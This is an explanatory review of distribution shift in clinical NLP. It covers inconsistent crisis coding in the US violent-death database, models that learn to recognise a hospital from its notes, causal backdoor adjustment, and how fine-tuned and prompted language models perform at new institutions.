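Virginia's abstractors coded a crisis in 58% of physical health records and Oregon's in 16%. Connecticut, which joined later, had one family crisis in 628 records. Different habits in using the crisis field seem a likelier explanation for much of this variation than real differences between the people who died, or investigators asking more questions in some places than in others. Those could explain some of it, but it is hard to believe that family problems were four times as likely to be acute in Massachusetts as in South Carolina, or almost never acute in Connecticut. A model's trouble with unfamiliar wording can't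 explain the variation, because these counts come from the abstractors' codes and don't involve a model.

### Separating the two shifts

The distinction between covariate and concept shift has an exact form. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) writes it as

I(x, y; t) = I(x; t) + I(y; t | x)

As before, x is the text, y is its label, and t is the data set a record belongs to, here the state. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is the total distribution shift. The first term on the right, covariate shift, is how much knowing the narrative helps identify its state. The second term, concept shift, is how much knowing the state helps predict the code once the narrative is known.

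The second term can be above zero even if abstractors everywhere follow the same rule, because some codes depend on facts missing from the narrative. Abstractors in two states could then code the same short narrative differently even if they agree on what counts as a crisis.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a similar division to a model's errors. Call the training state P and the new state Q. For a given text x, let R_P(x) be the model's expected error when scored with P's labels and R_Q(x) its expected error with Q's. The method compares the two on S, a set of texts of the kinds that both states produce. The change in average error is then the sum of three steps:

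1. from P's texts to the shared texts, keeping P's labels
2. from P's labels to Q's labels, keeping the shared texts
3. from the shared texts to Q's texts, keeping Q's labels

The first and third steps measure the effect of different texts, and the second measures the effect of different labels. In an invented example, a model is wrong on 10% of P's records. Its error rises to 14% on the shared texts with P's labels, 22% on the same texts with Q's labels, and 25% on all of Q's records. Of the 15-point increase, 7 points come from the texts (4 + 3) and 8 from the labels.

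Shared texts are hard to find because hardly any two death narratives are identical, so researchers have to decide which ones are similar enough to compare. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual definition of concept shift fails where the two sites' inputs don't overlap, and proposes a version that researchers can estimate from samples. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) suggests its method could handle text by first reducing it to a short list of numbers or extracted concepts, but says analysing text directly needs more work.

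Any such reduction can discard details that the correct code depends on. If "argued with mother last night" and "argued with mother last month" are reduced to the same concept, and coders correctly code them differently, the difference will look like concept shift.

An average can also hide a disagreement that affects only some deaths, such as those of teenagers who had argued with their parents. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for subgroups where either kind of shift causes a large drop in performance. It would suit the NVDRS if the subgroups were big enough.

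### Finding the disputed labels

Wang, Zhou and colleagues next tried to find the individual records behind the inconsistency, using Ohio and Colorado as examples. They chose these states because both had many positive cases and better scores than other states in the 2023 study.

The researchers pooled the target state's records with records from other states, shuffled them and divided them into five parts, or folds. They trained a model on four folds, used it to predict the codes in the fifth, and rotated until every record had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it. They repeated this four more times with different random seeds, giving each record five predictions, and flagged a record only if all five disagreed with its recorded code.

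| | Ohio, labels flagged | Colorado, labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Family relationship | 159 of 1,077 (14.8%) | 254 of 3,315 (7.7%) |
| Physical health | 324 of 2,328 (13.9%) | 294 of 6,019 (4.9%) |
| Mental health | 143 of 9,654 (1.5%) | 168 of 8,534 (2.0%) |

The five models had the same design and trained on mostly the same records, so they were far from independent, and requiring all five to be wrong is a less strict test than it sounds. If each model had an independent 30% chance of being wrong about a record, all five would be wrong for only about one record in 400. The much higher rates for family and physical health crises show that the models tended to fail on the same records. Either wrong labels or narratives that are hard for BioBERT to interpret would cause that.

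Only 204 of Colorado's 8,534 mental health records were positive, so a program that always answered "no" would contradict just 2.4% of the labels. The low rates for mental health are therefore not a sign of careful coding.

Two annotators trained on the coding manual reviewed Ohio's 159 flagged family labels to find out how many were real errors. They agreed closely (kappa 0.893) and settled their differences by discussion. They judged 89 of the labels wrong. In 87 of these, the abstractor had failed to code a crisis that the narrative supported, and in the other two had coded one wrongly.

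Correcting the 89 labels would raise Ohio's count of family crises from 470 to 555, an 18% increase, which is substantial for anyone using the database to study family conflict and suicide. Nearly all the errors were omissions, which makes sense because someone working through a long list of possible circumstances can easily miss one, while coding a crisis requires a deliberate entry.

The other 70 flags, or 44%, were false alarms. So the flags are useful for choosing which records a person should check, but the method can't safely correct labels by itself.

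The annotators didn't review a sample of unflagged labels, so we don't know from this study how common errors were in the rest of Ohio's records. Ranjit, Cho and colleagues partly filled this gap with a later study of the same database, *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025). They compared abstractors' codes with the answers of Llama-3-70B, a large language model, on six items where the two often disagreed. A suicide prevention expert then coded 150 narratives from the disagreements and 150 from the agreements, without seeing either answer. The expert found the abstractor's code inconsistent with the narrative in 38% of the disagreements and 13% of the agreements.

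A model's disagreement therefore helps identify bad labels, but its agreement is only weak evidence that a label is correct. Suppose the model and the abstractors agree on 650 of 1,000 labels, roughly the rate for these items. At the expert's rates, 133 of the 350 disagreements and 85 of the 650 agreements would involve inconsistent labels, so checking only the disagreements would miss about four in ten of the inconsistent labels. These figures don't give an error rate for Ohio's family crisis labels, because they come from a different kind of model and from items that Ranjit and colleagues chose for their low agreement. They do make it unlikely that the 918 unflagged labels were all correct.

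### Correcting labels and removing them

After the review, Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained models on records from Ohio and other states, using either Ohio's original family labels or the corrected ones. Correcting the labels raised F1 from 0.691 to 0.733 on the other states' test records and from 0.679 to 0.714 on Ohio's. It helped whether the model trained on Ohio's records first or last.

The gain outside Ohio is more convincing than the gain within it. If some corrected labels were in Ohio's test set, the labels used for scoring changed along with the training data, which could raise the score without improving the model.

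The result is good evidence that omissions in the codes harm a model, but weaker evidence that Ohio's abstractors code differently from those in other states. Cleaner training labels generally produce a better model, and could do so even if every state omitted crises equally often. To show that Ohio was unusual, annotators would have to review other states' records in the same way and find fewer omissions. In a webinar for AMIA, a US medical informatics association, two of the researchers argued that inconsistent labels, both between states and within a single state, can be one of the main causes of the performance gap. The Ohio review fits inconsistency within a state at least as well as inconsistency between states.

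The researchers also tried removing every flagged record from the training set without any human review. For comparison, they removed the same number of records at random. The table gives the average F1 over five runs on the other states' test records.

| | All records | After random removal | After removing flagged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, family relationship | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.713 |
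| Ohio, physical health | 0.645 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Ohio, mental health | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.600 |
| Colorado, family relationship | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.726 |
| Colorado, physical health | 0.684 | 0.690 | 0.694 |
| Colorado, mental health | 0.574 | 0.587 | 0.607 |

(The preprint's run-by-run scores have Ohio's family and physical health results the other way round. The gains are almost the same, so this makes little difference.)

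Removing flagged records raised F1 by an average of 0.022, and removing records at random raised it by just under 0.010, more than 40% as much. Random removal may have helped because it left the training set with a smaller share of records from the target state. The gain could also be due to chance, since Ohio's mental health score ranged from 0.547 to 0.600 over the five runs with all records included.

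The remaining improvement of about 0.012 does not show that the removed labels were wrong, because F1 would tend to rise even if they were merely unusual. The method flags a record when its label conflicts with what models learn from the pooled data. Removing such records brings the training set closer to the most common way of coding, which the other states' test labels mostly follow. The correction experiment is less open to this objection because people compared each label with the manual before changing it.

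Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the flagged labels could distort research on who experiences these crises. In Colorado's original codes, Black people who died by suicide had 0.68 times the odds of a mental health crisis that white people had (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93). Removing the flagged records lowered this odds ratio to 0.51, while removing records at random left it at 0.67. But the confidence interval for 0.51 ran from 0.07 to 3.70, wide enough to include large differences in either direction. For family crises in Ohio, removing the flagged records changed the corresponding odds ratio only from 1.53 to 1.51. Inconsistent codes could bias comparisons between groups, but these results are too imprecise to show that they did.

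A more basic limitation of pooled training is that it treats the majority's convention as correct. Suppose abstractors in nine states ignore arguments with parents unless an investigator mentions them as a cause, while those in a tenth state follow the manual's example and code them. A model trained on all ten states' records will mostly learn to ignore the arguments, and the method will flag the tenth state's correct codes as mistakes. Deleting those codes would raise F1 in the other nine states but make the data worse. A reviewer with the manual could keep them, but would never see the arguments that the other nine states left out, because the model's predictions on those records match the abstractors' codes.

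## Can pooling records from several hospitals mislead a model?

The national suicide model learned from every state's narratives at once. Abstractors coded physical health crises far more often in Virginia than in Oregon, so a model that recognises Virginia's stock phrases could predict a crisis more often there and usually be right, whatever health details the narrative contains. Pooling hospital records carries the same risk. It gives a model more examples and more varied wording, which often helps, but it also lets the model learn which hospital a note came from.

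Pooling records from several hospitals can mislead a model through confounding by provenance, where the model predicts a record's label by recognising which hospital it came from. Ding (2024) describes two conditions for this in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*. The text has to differ between sites, for example in section headings or dialect, so that the model can recognise the source. The share of positive labels also has to differ, so that knowing the source helps predict the label.

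### A model that recognises only the hospital

In an invented example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 notes to a project on drug use. At Hospital A, 800 of the notes are positive, and at Hospital B, 200 are. Staff at A title the relevant section "SOCIAL HX", while staff at B title it "Social History". A model that uses only this heading labels every note from A positive and every note from B negative.

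| | Positive at A | Positive at B | Correct at A | Correct at B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records like the training data | 80% | 20% | 800 | 800 | 80% |
| After the rates reverse | 20% | 80% | 200 | 200 | 20% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The rates could reverse for ordinary reasons, for example if A had supplied notes from its addiction clinic and B from its maternity ward, and the two later swapped services. Half of all notes are positive in both rows, so anyone monitoring only the overall rate would miss the change. Ding calls this change provenance shift, meaning that P(y | z), the share of positive labels at site z, differs between training and use.

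A random split hides the problem. If the developer shuffles the 2,000 notes and sets aside 400 for testing, about 200 will come from each hospital, with about 80% positive at one and 20% at the other. The heading predicts the label as well on the test notes as on the training notes, so the model scores about 80%. Cross-validation, or testing on another 10,000 notes from the same two hospitals, would give about the same score. These are all internal tests, although including two hospitals may make them look like evidence that the model works across hospitals. To measure how the model does without a familiar heading, the developer would have to test it on a hospital left out of training.

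Separate results for each hospital help only if the developer picks the right measure. The heading-only model is correct for 80% of notes at both A and B, but its AUC within either hospital is 0.5 because it gives every note from the same hospital the same score. Its AUC on the pooled notes is 0.80 because most pairs of a positive and a negative note come from different hospitals.

### Recognising the hospital from an X-ray

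The best-known demonstration of this with real records used medical images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to identify which hospital system had taken a chest X-ray. It was right for 8,386 of 8,388 test images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 22,050 of 22,062 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Metal markers that technicians place in the picture helped, but the network could also identify the hospital system from most regions of the image alone.

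Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays to detect pneumonia had an AUC of 0.931 on a pooled test, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Its AUC was 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets with equal numbers of patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 on data from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled data and fell to 0.641 on Indiana data. The rise is well established, but the fall is less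 certain because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

Pooling may still have helped the model. The network trained on all the images from both hospitals did better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone (0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725), although the same 39 cases make this comparison imprecise too. But pooling clearly made the internal test results far too optimistic.

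The source a model learns to recognize can also be a department within one hospital. Another network could tell without error whether a scan came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Clinical notes also differ by department, because each has its own templates and patients.

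### The backdoor adjustment

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the backdoor adjustment for estimating the effect of one thing on another when a third influences both. In an example from Ding, a researcher wants to know how chronic kidney disease affects mortality. Older people are more likely to have the disease and more likely to die, so simply comparing death rates between people with and without it partly measures the effect of age. The adjustment makes this comparison among people of the same age, then averages the results over the ages in the whole population.

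In a text classifier, the hospital takes the place of age:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

Here x is the text, y is the label and z is the hospital. Σz means adding up the results for all the hospitals. P(y | x, z) is the probability of the label given the text and the hospital, and P(z) is the hospital's share of the training records. do(x) means that somebody sets x instead of observing it, which would break the link between text and hospital. Nobody sets the text of a note, but the formula can still be used to predict the label, and Ding calls the diagram behind this use "non-causal".

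The recipe is easier to understand next to what an ordinary classifier estimates:

P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

Only the last term differs. P(z | x) is the probability that a note with text x came from hospital z. If the note is headed "SOCIAL HX", this probability is almost 1 for Hospital A. The adjustment replaces P(z | x) with P(z), which is 0.5 for each hospital regardless of the heading.

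Suppose the clinical content of a note multiplies the odds of drug use by four. Under Hospital A's heading, an ordinary classifier would raise the odds from that hospital's starting 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. Under Hospital B's heading, it would raise them from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50%. The adjusted classifier averages the two probabilities, giving the note 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 50% = 72% under either heading.

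This calculation needs the probability that a note headed "SOCIAL HX" would be positive at Hospital B, which has no such notes. The classifier has to fill the gap with an assumption. Virgile Landeiro and Aron Culotta, who adapted the method to text, used logistic regression, which assumes that each word has the same effect at every hospital:

logit P(y | x, z) = β0 + β1x + β2z

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the βs are weights that the model learns. β1 stands for a whole list of weights, one for each feature of the text, and β2 does the same for the hospitals. The procedure has three steps:

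1. In training, add an indicator of the hospital to each note's features, multiplied by a constant v.
2. For a new note, ignore where it came from and calculate the probability once for each training hospital, as if the note had come from there.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each hospital by its share of the training records.

The constant v is there because training methods usually penalise large weights. With v = 10, the hospital indicator needs a tenth of the weight it would need with v = 1 to have the same effect, so accounting for the difference in rates through the indicator incurs a smaller penalty than doing so through dozens of words typical of one hospital.

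Most of the benefit comes from this first step. The probability for every hospital increases with β1x, so averaging the probabilities can't change which of two notes scores higher. Measures based on ranking, such as the AUC, therefore improve only because training with the hospital indicator changes the words' weights.

### Drug use in notes from Seattle and Boston

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on the social history sections of 2,528 notes about chronic pain patients at the University of Washington (UW) in Seattle and 1,877 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive care database. The label marked whether a note documented current or past drug abuse, and 41.1% of the UW notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC-III notes did.

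The researchers chose drug abuse over outcomes such as alcohol use and employment because its rates differed most between the sources. The people who compiled the collection deliberately selected many notes likely to mention risk factors, and this selection may have affected the two sets differently, so the gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference between Seattle and Boston.

For each experiment, the researchers drew 2,000 training notes and 500 test notes without using any note twice. They fixed the training rates at 50% positive for UW and 20% for MIMIC, so the ratio of MIMIC's rate to UW's was 0.4. In the test notes, they varied this ratio from 0 to 10. They also varied MIMIC's share of the notes from 10% to 90%, but within each experiment they kept that share and the overall positive rate the same in training and testing. With equal numbers from each source, 35% of notes are positive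 overall, and a test ratio of 2.5 swaps the two rates, to 20% for UW and 50% for MIMIC. The researchers ran each of the 1,287 workable combinations five times with different random draws.

They turned each note into numbers in two ways. The first recorded a one or a zero for each word, depending on whether the note contained it. The second used Sentence-BERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A logistic regression then predicted the label from either set of numbers, with or without the adjustment.

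The adjustment improved on the unadjusted model only when the ratio shifted towards more positive notes from MIMIC. This is expected, because the unadjusted model had learned that notes in UW's style are more often positive. If the ratio shifts further towards UW instead, that shortcut becomes even more reliable, and a model that doesn't use it gains nothing. A difference between training and test data can therefore make a confounded model look better.

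Ding's dissertation includes a harsher test, in which one source had five times the positive rate of the other. The table gives AUPRCs for test notes in which UW had the higher rate.

| | Trained with UW's rate higher | Trained with MIMIC's rate higher |
|---|---|---|
| Words present, unadjusted | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Words present, adjusted | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sentence-BERT, unadjusted | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Sentence-BERT, adjusted | 0.93 | 0.94 |

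After adjustment, the model's performance hardly depended on which source had more positives in the training notes. The adjustment lowered performance by 0.02 to 0.03 when the training and test notes had the same imbalance. The pattern was much the same when MIMIC had the higher rate of positives in the test notes.

Sentence-BERT's performance fell more than the simple word list's when the imbalance reversed, perhaps because the 384 numbers it uses to represent a note also reflect the note's general style. It also gained more from the adjustment but still ended slightly behind the word list, which suits a task that depends largely on whether a note names a drug.

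### Larger models and stronger corrections

Ding also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, RoBERTa (a refined version of BERT) and Llama-2 7B (a large language model Meta released in 2023). On the drug notes, reversing the imbalance hardly affected Llama-2, whose AUPRC was always at least 0.95.

Llama-2 did much worse on a harder task, finding distorted thinking, such as catastrophising, in what people with mental illness write and say. The two sources were patients' text messages to their clinicians and transcribed audio diaries by people who hear voices. When the same source had five times the other's rate of distorted thinking in both the training and test data, Llama-2 scored 0.81 or 0.85, depending on which source had the higher rate. When the imbalance was reversed in the test data, it scored 0.57 or 0.54. Evidently, a bigger model can still rely on the source when the label is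 hard to find in the text.

A hospital indicator is easy to add to a logistic regression but not to a fine-tuned language model, so Ding tried changing Llama-2's weights after training. Ding trained one copy of the model to predict the label and another to tell the two sources apart, then used the second copy's weight changes to cancel the source's influence on the first.

| Llama-2 on distorted thinking | Same imbalance in training and test | Reversed imbalance |
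|---|---|---|
| Diaries have the higher rate in training | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| With edited weights | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Messages have the higher rate in training | | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| With edited weights | 0.47 | 0.86 |

The edited model did well only when the imbalance reversed. The edit seems to have overcorrected, so that signs of a record's source that once counted in favour of a positive label now count against it. The strength of the edit is adjustable, and these results use the setting that Ding's search selected as best. A hospital has no data on a future shift, so it can't run that search for one. If the rates stayed the same, the hospital would do far better with the unedited model.

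A less drastic correction is to rebalance the training data. Ding added examples until both sources had the same positive rate, in one version by blending the model's internal representations of existing texts. Ding tested this with RoBERTa on three data sets, the third of which, on hate speech, combined web forum posts with examples written by annotators. Average AUPRC rose from 0.57 to 0.78 when the imbalance between sources was reversed, and from 0.81 to 0.88 when it was unchanged. But blending extra examples without equalising the rates gave 0.73 and 0.83, so much of the improvement probably came from more varied training data.

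### When the hospital is legitimate evidence

A model should still sometimes take into account where a note came from. A cancer centre sees more pulmonary embolism than a general hospital, and a doctor who knew which one a patient was in would consider that.

A link between hospital and label can mislead a model if it does not hold where the model is used. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* makes this distinction for brain scans, using an example in which men have higher clinical scores than women in the researchers' sample but not in the population they want to study. A model should not learn that link between sex and score. UW's higher rate of drug abuse is probably an artefact of this kind, but the cancer centre's embolisms are not.

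A difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals can be partly real and partly a result of labelling. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, so more of them probably did have pneumonia. But Zech and colleagues also labelled Mount Sinai's images more liberally, counting a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. A model for use at Mount Sinai should keep the real difference. The labelling difference is concept shift, and adjusting for the hospital can't determine which labelling rule is right. Averaging over hospitals with different rules could even produce a compromise that is wrong at all of them.

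If the difference in rates is real and the model will be used only at the same hospitals, giving it the hospital as an explicit input from the record system is safer than letting it infer the hospital from headings. Staff can then see how much the hospital affects predictions and adjust this when the rates change. That would be harder with a heading such as "SOCIAL HX", whose effect could be spread over thousands of weights.

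Even after the adjustment, the model's probabilities can be wrong at a new hospital with a different rate of positive notes. The invented note above got an adjusted probability of 72%, based on two hospitals where half of all notes were positive. At a third hospital with a rate of 5%, the same clinical content would raise the odds from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%. The adjusted model might still rank the notes well, but somebody would have to correct its probabilities for the local rate.

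Removing signs of the hospital can also remove medical information. UW's notes came from chronic pain patients, so the words "chronic pain" help identify the source, but they may also be evidence about drug use. If nearly all of UW's notes contain them and hardly any of MIMIC's do, a logistic regression can't separate the effect of pain from the effect of being at UW, and the adjustment will tend to attribute the effect to the hospital.

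Similar trade-offs arise with other groups, such as men and women. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to stop a BERT model from using signs of a speaker's gender to detect dementia in transcripts. They set to zero some of the weights that changed most both when the model learned to detect dementia and when it learned to identify gender. In one strongly imbalanced test, this reduced the gap between men's and women's false positive rates from 0.23 to 0.03, while the AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. The data sets were small and the sampling repeated many transcripts, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

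Dementia rates differ between men and women, and Sheng and colleagues accept that this is clinically meaningful, but they argue that a model should assess speech independently of gender. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure signs of dementia in how somebody talks. A clinic that wants the best estimate of a patient's risk could add sex back as a separate, visible input.

Testing on pooled records can exaggerate how much accuracy a model loses when site information is removed. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* describes models for predicting COVID-19 at four groups of English hospitals. An ordinary neural network had an AUC of 0.891, and two versions designed to suppress differences between the hospitals had 0.882 and 0.879. But the test patients came from all four hospital groups, and a model can score higher on a pooled test like this by recognising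 the hospital. Some or all of the drop of about 0.01 could come from losing that shortcut. Comparing the models' AUCs within each hospital group would show whether they had also become worse at telling patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

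## Do large language models remove the problem?

A model can learn to use a hospital's headings as a shortcut only by training on that hospital's labelled notes. A prompted large language model does not need this training. Its developer has already trained it on a very wide range of text, and hospital staff describe the task in a prompt instead of supplying thousands of labelled examples. A second hospital can use the same model and prompt.

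### What a prompt can and cannot supply

Broad training should help most with differences in wording. A small model fine-tuned at a hospital where everyone writes "SOB" may have seen too few examples of "dyspnea" to connect the two. An LLM's training text contains many examples of both, along with misspellings, clipped phrases and several languages, so covariate shift should reduce its accuracy less. That coverage is uneven, though. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (2025), which describes a model trained on notes from Nantes, links some of the model's errors to a tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces) built mainly around English.

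Because a prompted model hasn't learned from any one team of annotators, it also avoids learning the wrong hospital's rule, but it still needs to be given the right one. An LLM can easily work out that "Hx PE 2019" in the invented note refers to an old clot, but it can't tell whether the project counts old clots. If the prompt doesn't specify this, the model's answer may match the annotators' labels at one hospital but not at the next. Concept shift therefore remains until somebody writes down the local rule.

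Local conventions cause similar trouble. Carrell's checklist had a pair of brackets between each symptom and the next, and a model can't work out from general medical knowledge which symptom a mark belongs to. Models also can't use documents they never receive, such as the dermatology records that one eMERGE site kept on paper.

Fine-tuning an LLM on one site's labels reintroduces that site's habits. Despite its size, the Llama-2 model that Ding fine-tuned to detect distorted thinking relied heavily on signs of where a text came from. The Australian self-harm system that kept its accuracy at Latrobe is an intermediate case, because it combined an LLM with a classifier trained on Melbourne's labels.

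Readers also have to check what "large language model" means in each paper. *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives* (Parker, 2025) uses the term "compact large language model" for distilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that needs fine-tuning for each task. Its results provide little evidence of how GPT or Llama performs when prompted.

### Fine-tuned models at four US institutions

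In *Social Determinants of Health Extraction From Clinical Notes Across Institutions*, Keloth, Selek and Chen (2025) set out to test models that extract patients' social circumstances from notes written at different institutions. A preprint of the work, *Large Language Models for Social Determinants of Health Information Extraction* (Keloth, Selek and colleagues, 2024), lists four sources: a psychiatric hospital in Harris County, Texas, the University of Texas physicians' practice, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the Mayo Clinic. Annotators marked 21 factors in each set of notes, first by type alone and then with a value, such as whether a person's housing was stable.

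The best system, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on the labelled notes, had an F1 over 0.9 for the types and over 0.84 for types with values. The models did well when they were trained and tested on one institution's notes, but Keloth and colleagues report remaining obstacles when they were trained at one institution and tested at another. They also found that documentation and label frequency varied substantially with the hospital, the type of note and the patients. A generative model fine-tuned at one site can evidently still have trouble at another. But the four sources differ in so many ways that we can't tell from the overall result which difference caused the trouble.

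### American models on Pakistani notes

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuned and prompted models on the same 200 discharge summaries and progress notes from a Pakistani cancer hospital. Six clinicians labelled every medical problem, test and treatment in the notes, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

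The researchers fine-tuned four BERT-type models on a public set of American notes with the same three kinds of label and tested them on the Pakistani notes, then did the reverse. For comparison, they also tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, without fine-tuning. The table gives the F1 scores.

| | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Trained and tested in Pakistan | Trained in Pakistan, tested on US notes |
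|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Models trained on the Pakistani notes performed only slightly worse on them than American models did on American notes, so most of the American models' loss on the Pakistani notes came from the change of collection. The Pakistani models lost even more on the American notes, although their training set was also smaller. This is evidence against the simple explanation that American models are biased and local ones are sound. Each model had learned the text and labelling conventions of one collection, which did not suit the other.

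GPT-3.5, which had trained on neither set of labels, had an F1 of 0.77 on the American notes and 0.91 on the Pakistani ones. The Pakistani score is higher than even the locally trained models' scores, but the comparison is doubtful because the researchers may have calculated GPT-3.5's scores differently. In every test of this kind, GPT-3.5's reported accuracy is identical to its recall. The other models' accuracy is much higher than their recall, because most words in a note belong to no medical concept and are easy to label correctly. Accuracy equals recall when recall is averaged over all the categories, weighted by their size. If the researchers averaged GPT-3.5's scores this way and included the easy words, its F1 is inflated relative to the other models'.

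The second task gives a fairer comparison. The models answered questions about a note, and the score (ROUGE-L) measured how much of the reference answer's word sequence they reproduced. Models fine-tuned on American notes scored 0.93 to 0.95 on notes from the US but only 0.29 to 0.60 on notes from Pakistan. GPT-3.5 scored 0.74 on the Pakistani notes, better than all of those models but worse than the ones trained locally, which scored 0.79 to 0.90. Phrasing may explain some of that remaining gap, since a correct answer in different words scores lower.

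GPT-3.5 had scored only 0.63 on the American questions, far below the fine-tuned models. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that the American benchmarks reward exact boundaries and wording, which a model trained to produce free text would not necessarily match. On this account, the fine-tuned models had partly learned how one project wanted its answers laid out, which raised their scores on the American questions but helped little in Pakistan.

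### From German sleep records to American discharge summaries

Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues report a much smaller loss in *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026). They used Mistral-24B, an LLM with 24 billion parameters, to identify six groups of conditions, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and stroke, in the records of patients at a sleep clinic in Bern. Its macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for the six groups) was 0.92 on 250 Bern records and 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database.

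A drop of 0.04 seems modest for a move from German to English and from a sleep clinic to general hospital admissions, but the labeling method also changed. In Bern, two physicians read each record and a third settled their disagreements. For the American notes, Deng and colleagues derived the labels from billing codes.

Billing codes and notes often disagree. If a hospital billed for high blood pressure but the discharge summary doesn't mention it, a model that reads the summary correctly will appear to have missed a case. The lower score in Boston came mainly from lower recall. Such mismatches would lower recall, but so would a failure to recognise American ways of describing the conditions, which Deng and colleagues suspect. Physicians would have to label the American summaries by the Bern rules to distinguish between these explanations.

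Deng and colleagues call this model fine-tuned, but they describe no training records or procedure. They may mean only that Mistral's developer had trained it to follow instructions, as "Instruct" in its name indicates, in which case it belongs with the prompted models.

The prompts became more local over time. Some records implied high blood pressure only through an abbreviation, a German term or a drug, so the team added lists of synonyms and examples of what not to count. These additions were sensible, but they show that a team can fit a prompt to one hospital's notes without changing the model's weights. Developers who revise a prompt until it works on their own records should expect to lose some of the improvement when they use it at another hospital.

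### One prompt at three Connecticut hospitals

*Automated Identification of Complex Percutaneous Coronary Intervention from Cardiac Catheterization Reports* (Bhatt, Warner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a prompted model can vary between hospitals. It used reports from three hospitals in the Yale New Haven system and kept the labels the same. A percutaneous coronary intervention opens a narrowed heart artery from the inside, usually with a balloon and a stent (a small mesh tube). It counts as complex if it meets any of six criteria, such as at least three stents or a total stent length over 60 mm.

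The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B one prompt with definitions, counting rules and examples, and did not fine-tune it. Four trainee cardiologists labelled the reports from all three hospitals, and a senior cardiologist checked their work. Complex procedures made up about 22% of interventions at every hospital. Neither a change of labelling team nor prevalence can therefore explain differences in the results.

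The model identified whether an intervention had taken place with 95.5% to 100% accuracy at the three hospitals. It was less accurate at identifying whether the intervention was complex, with accuracy of 88.2% at Yale New Haven Hospital, 77.7% at Lawrence and Memorial and 75.6% at Bridgeport. This difference between hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all the errors were false alarms. Across the three hospitals, the model missed 3 of 128 complex procedures but wrongly flagged 92 of 462 simpler ones. If its sensitivity was about the same everywhere, its specificity must have been roughly 86% at Yale New Haven and 70% at Bridgeport. About two thirds of the procedures it flagged at Yale New Haven would then be complex, compared with slightly under half at Bridgeport.

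The hospitals' reports differed in wording. Bhatt and colleagues compared pairs of reports by cosine similarity, as Sohn and colleagues did with asthma notes, and found a median of 0.05 for reports from different hospitals. When both reports came from Lawrence and Memorial, the median was 0.39, much higher than at the other two hospitals, so staff there probably followed a common pattern. The reports still weren't easy for the model. A consistent style helps only if the prompt suits it, and otherwise the model can repeat the same mistake in report after report.

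Some of the errors came from conventions that a cardiologist would recognise. For example, 16% of the model's stent-counting errors involved a balloon that the report identified only by brand name and length. In other cases the model counted two narrowings in one artery as two arteries, or mistook a blockage from a recent heart attack for a long-standing one. Bhatt and colleagues didn't break these errors down by hospital, so it isn't clear which errors account for Bridgeport's low score. The mix of procedures could also have differed between hospitals in ways that the overall share of complex ones doesn't capture.

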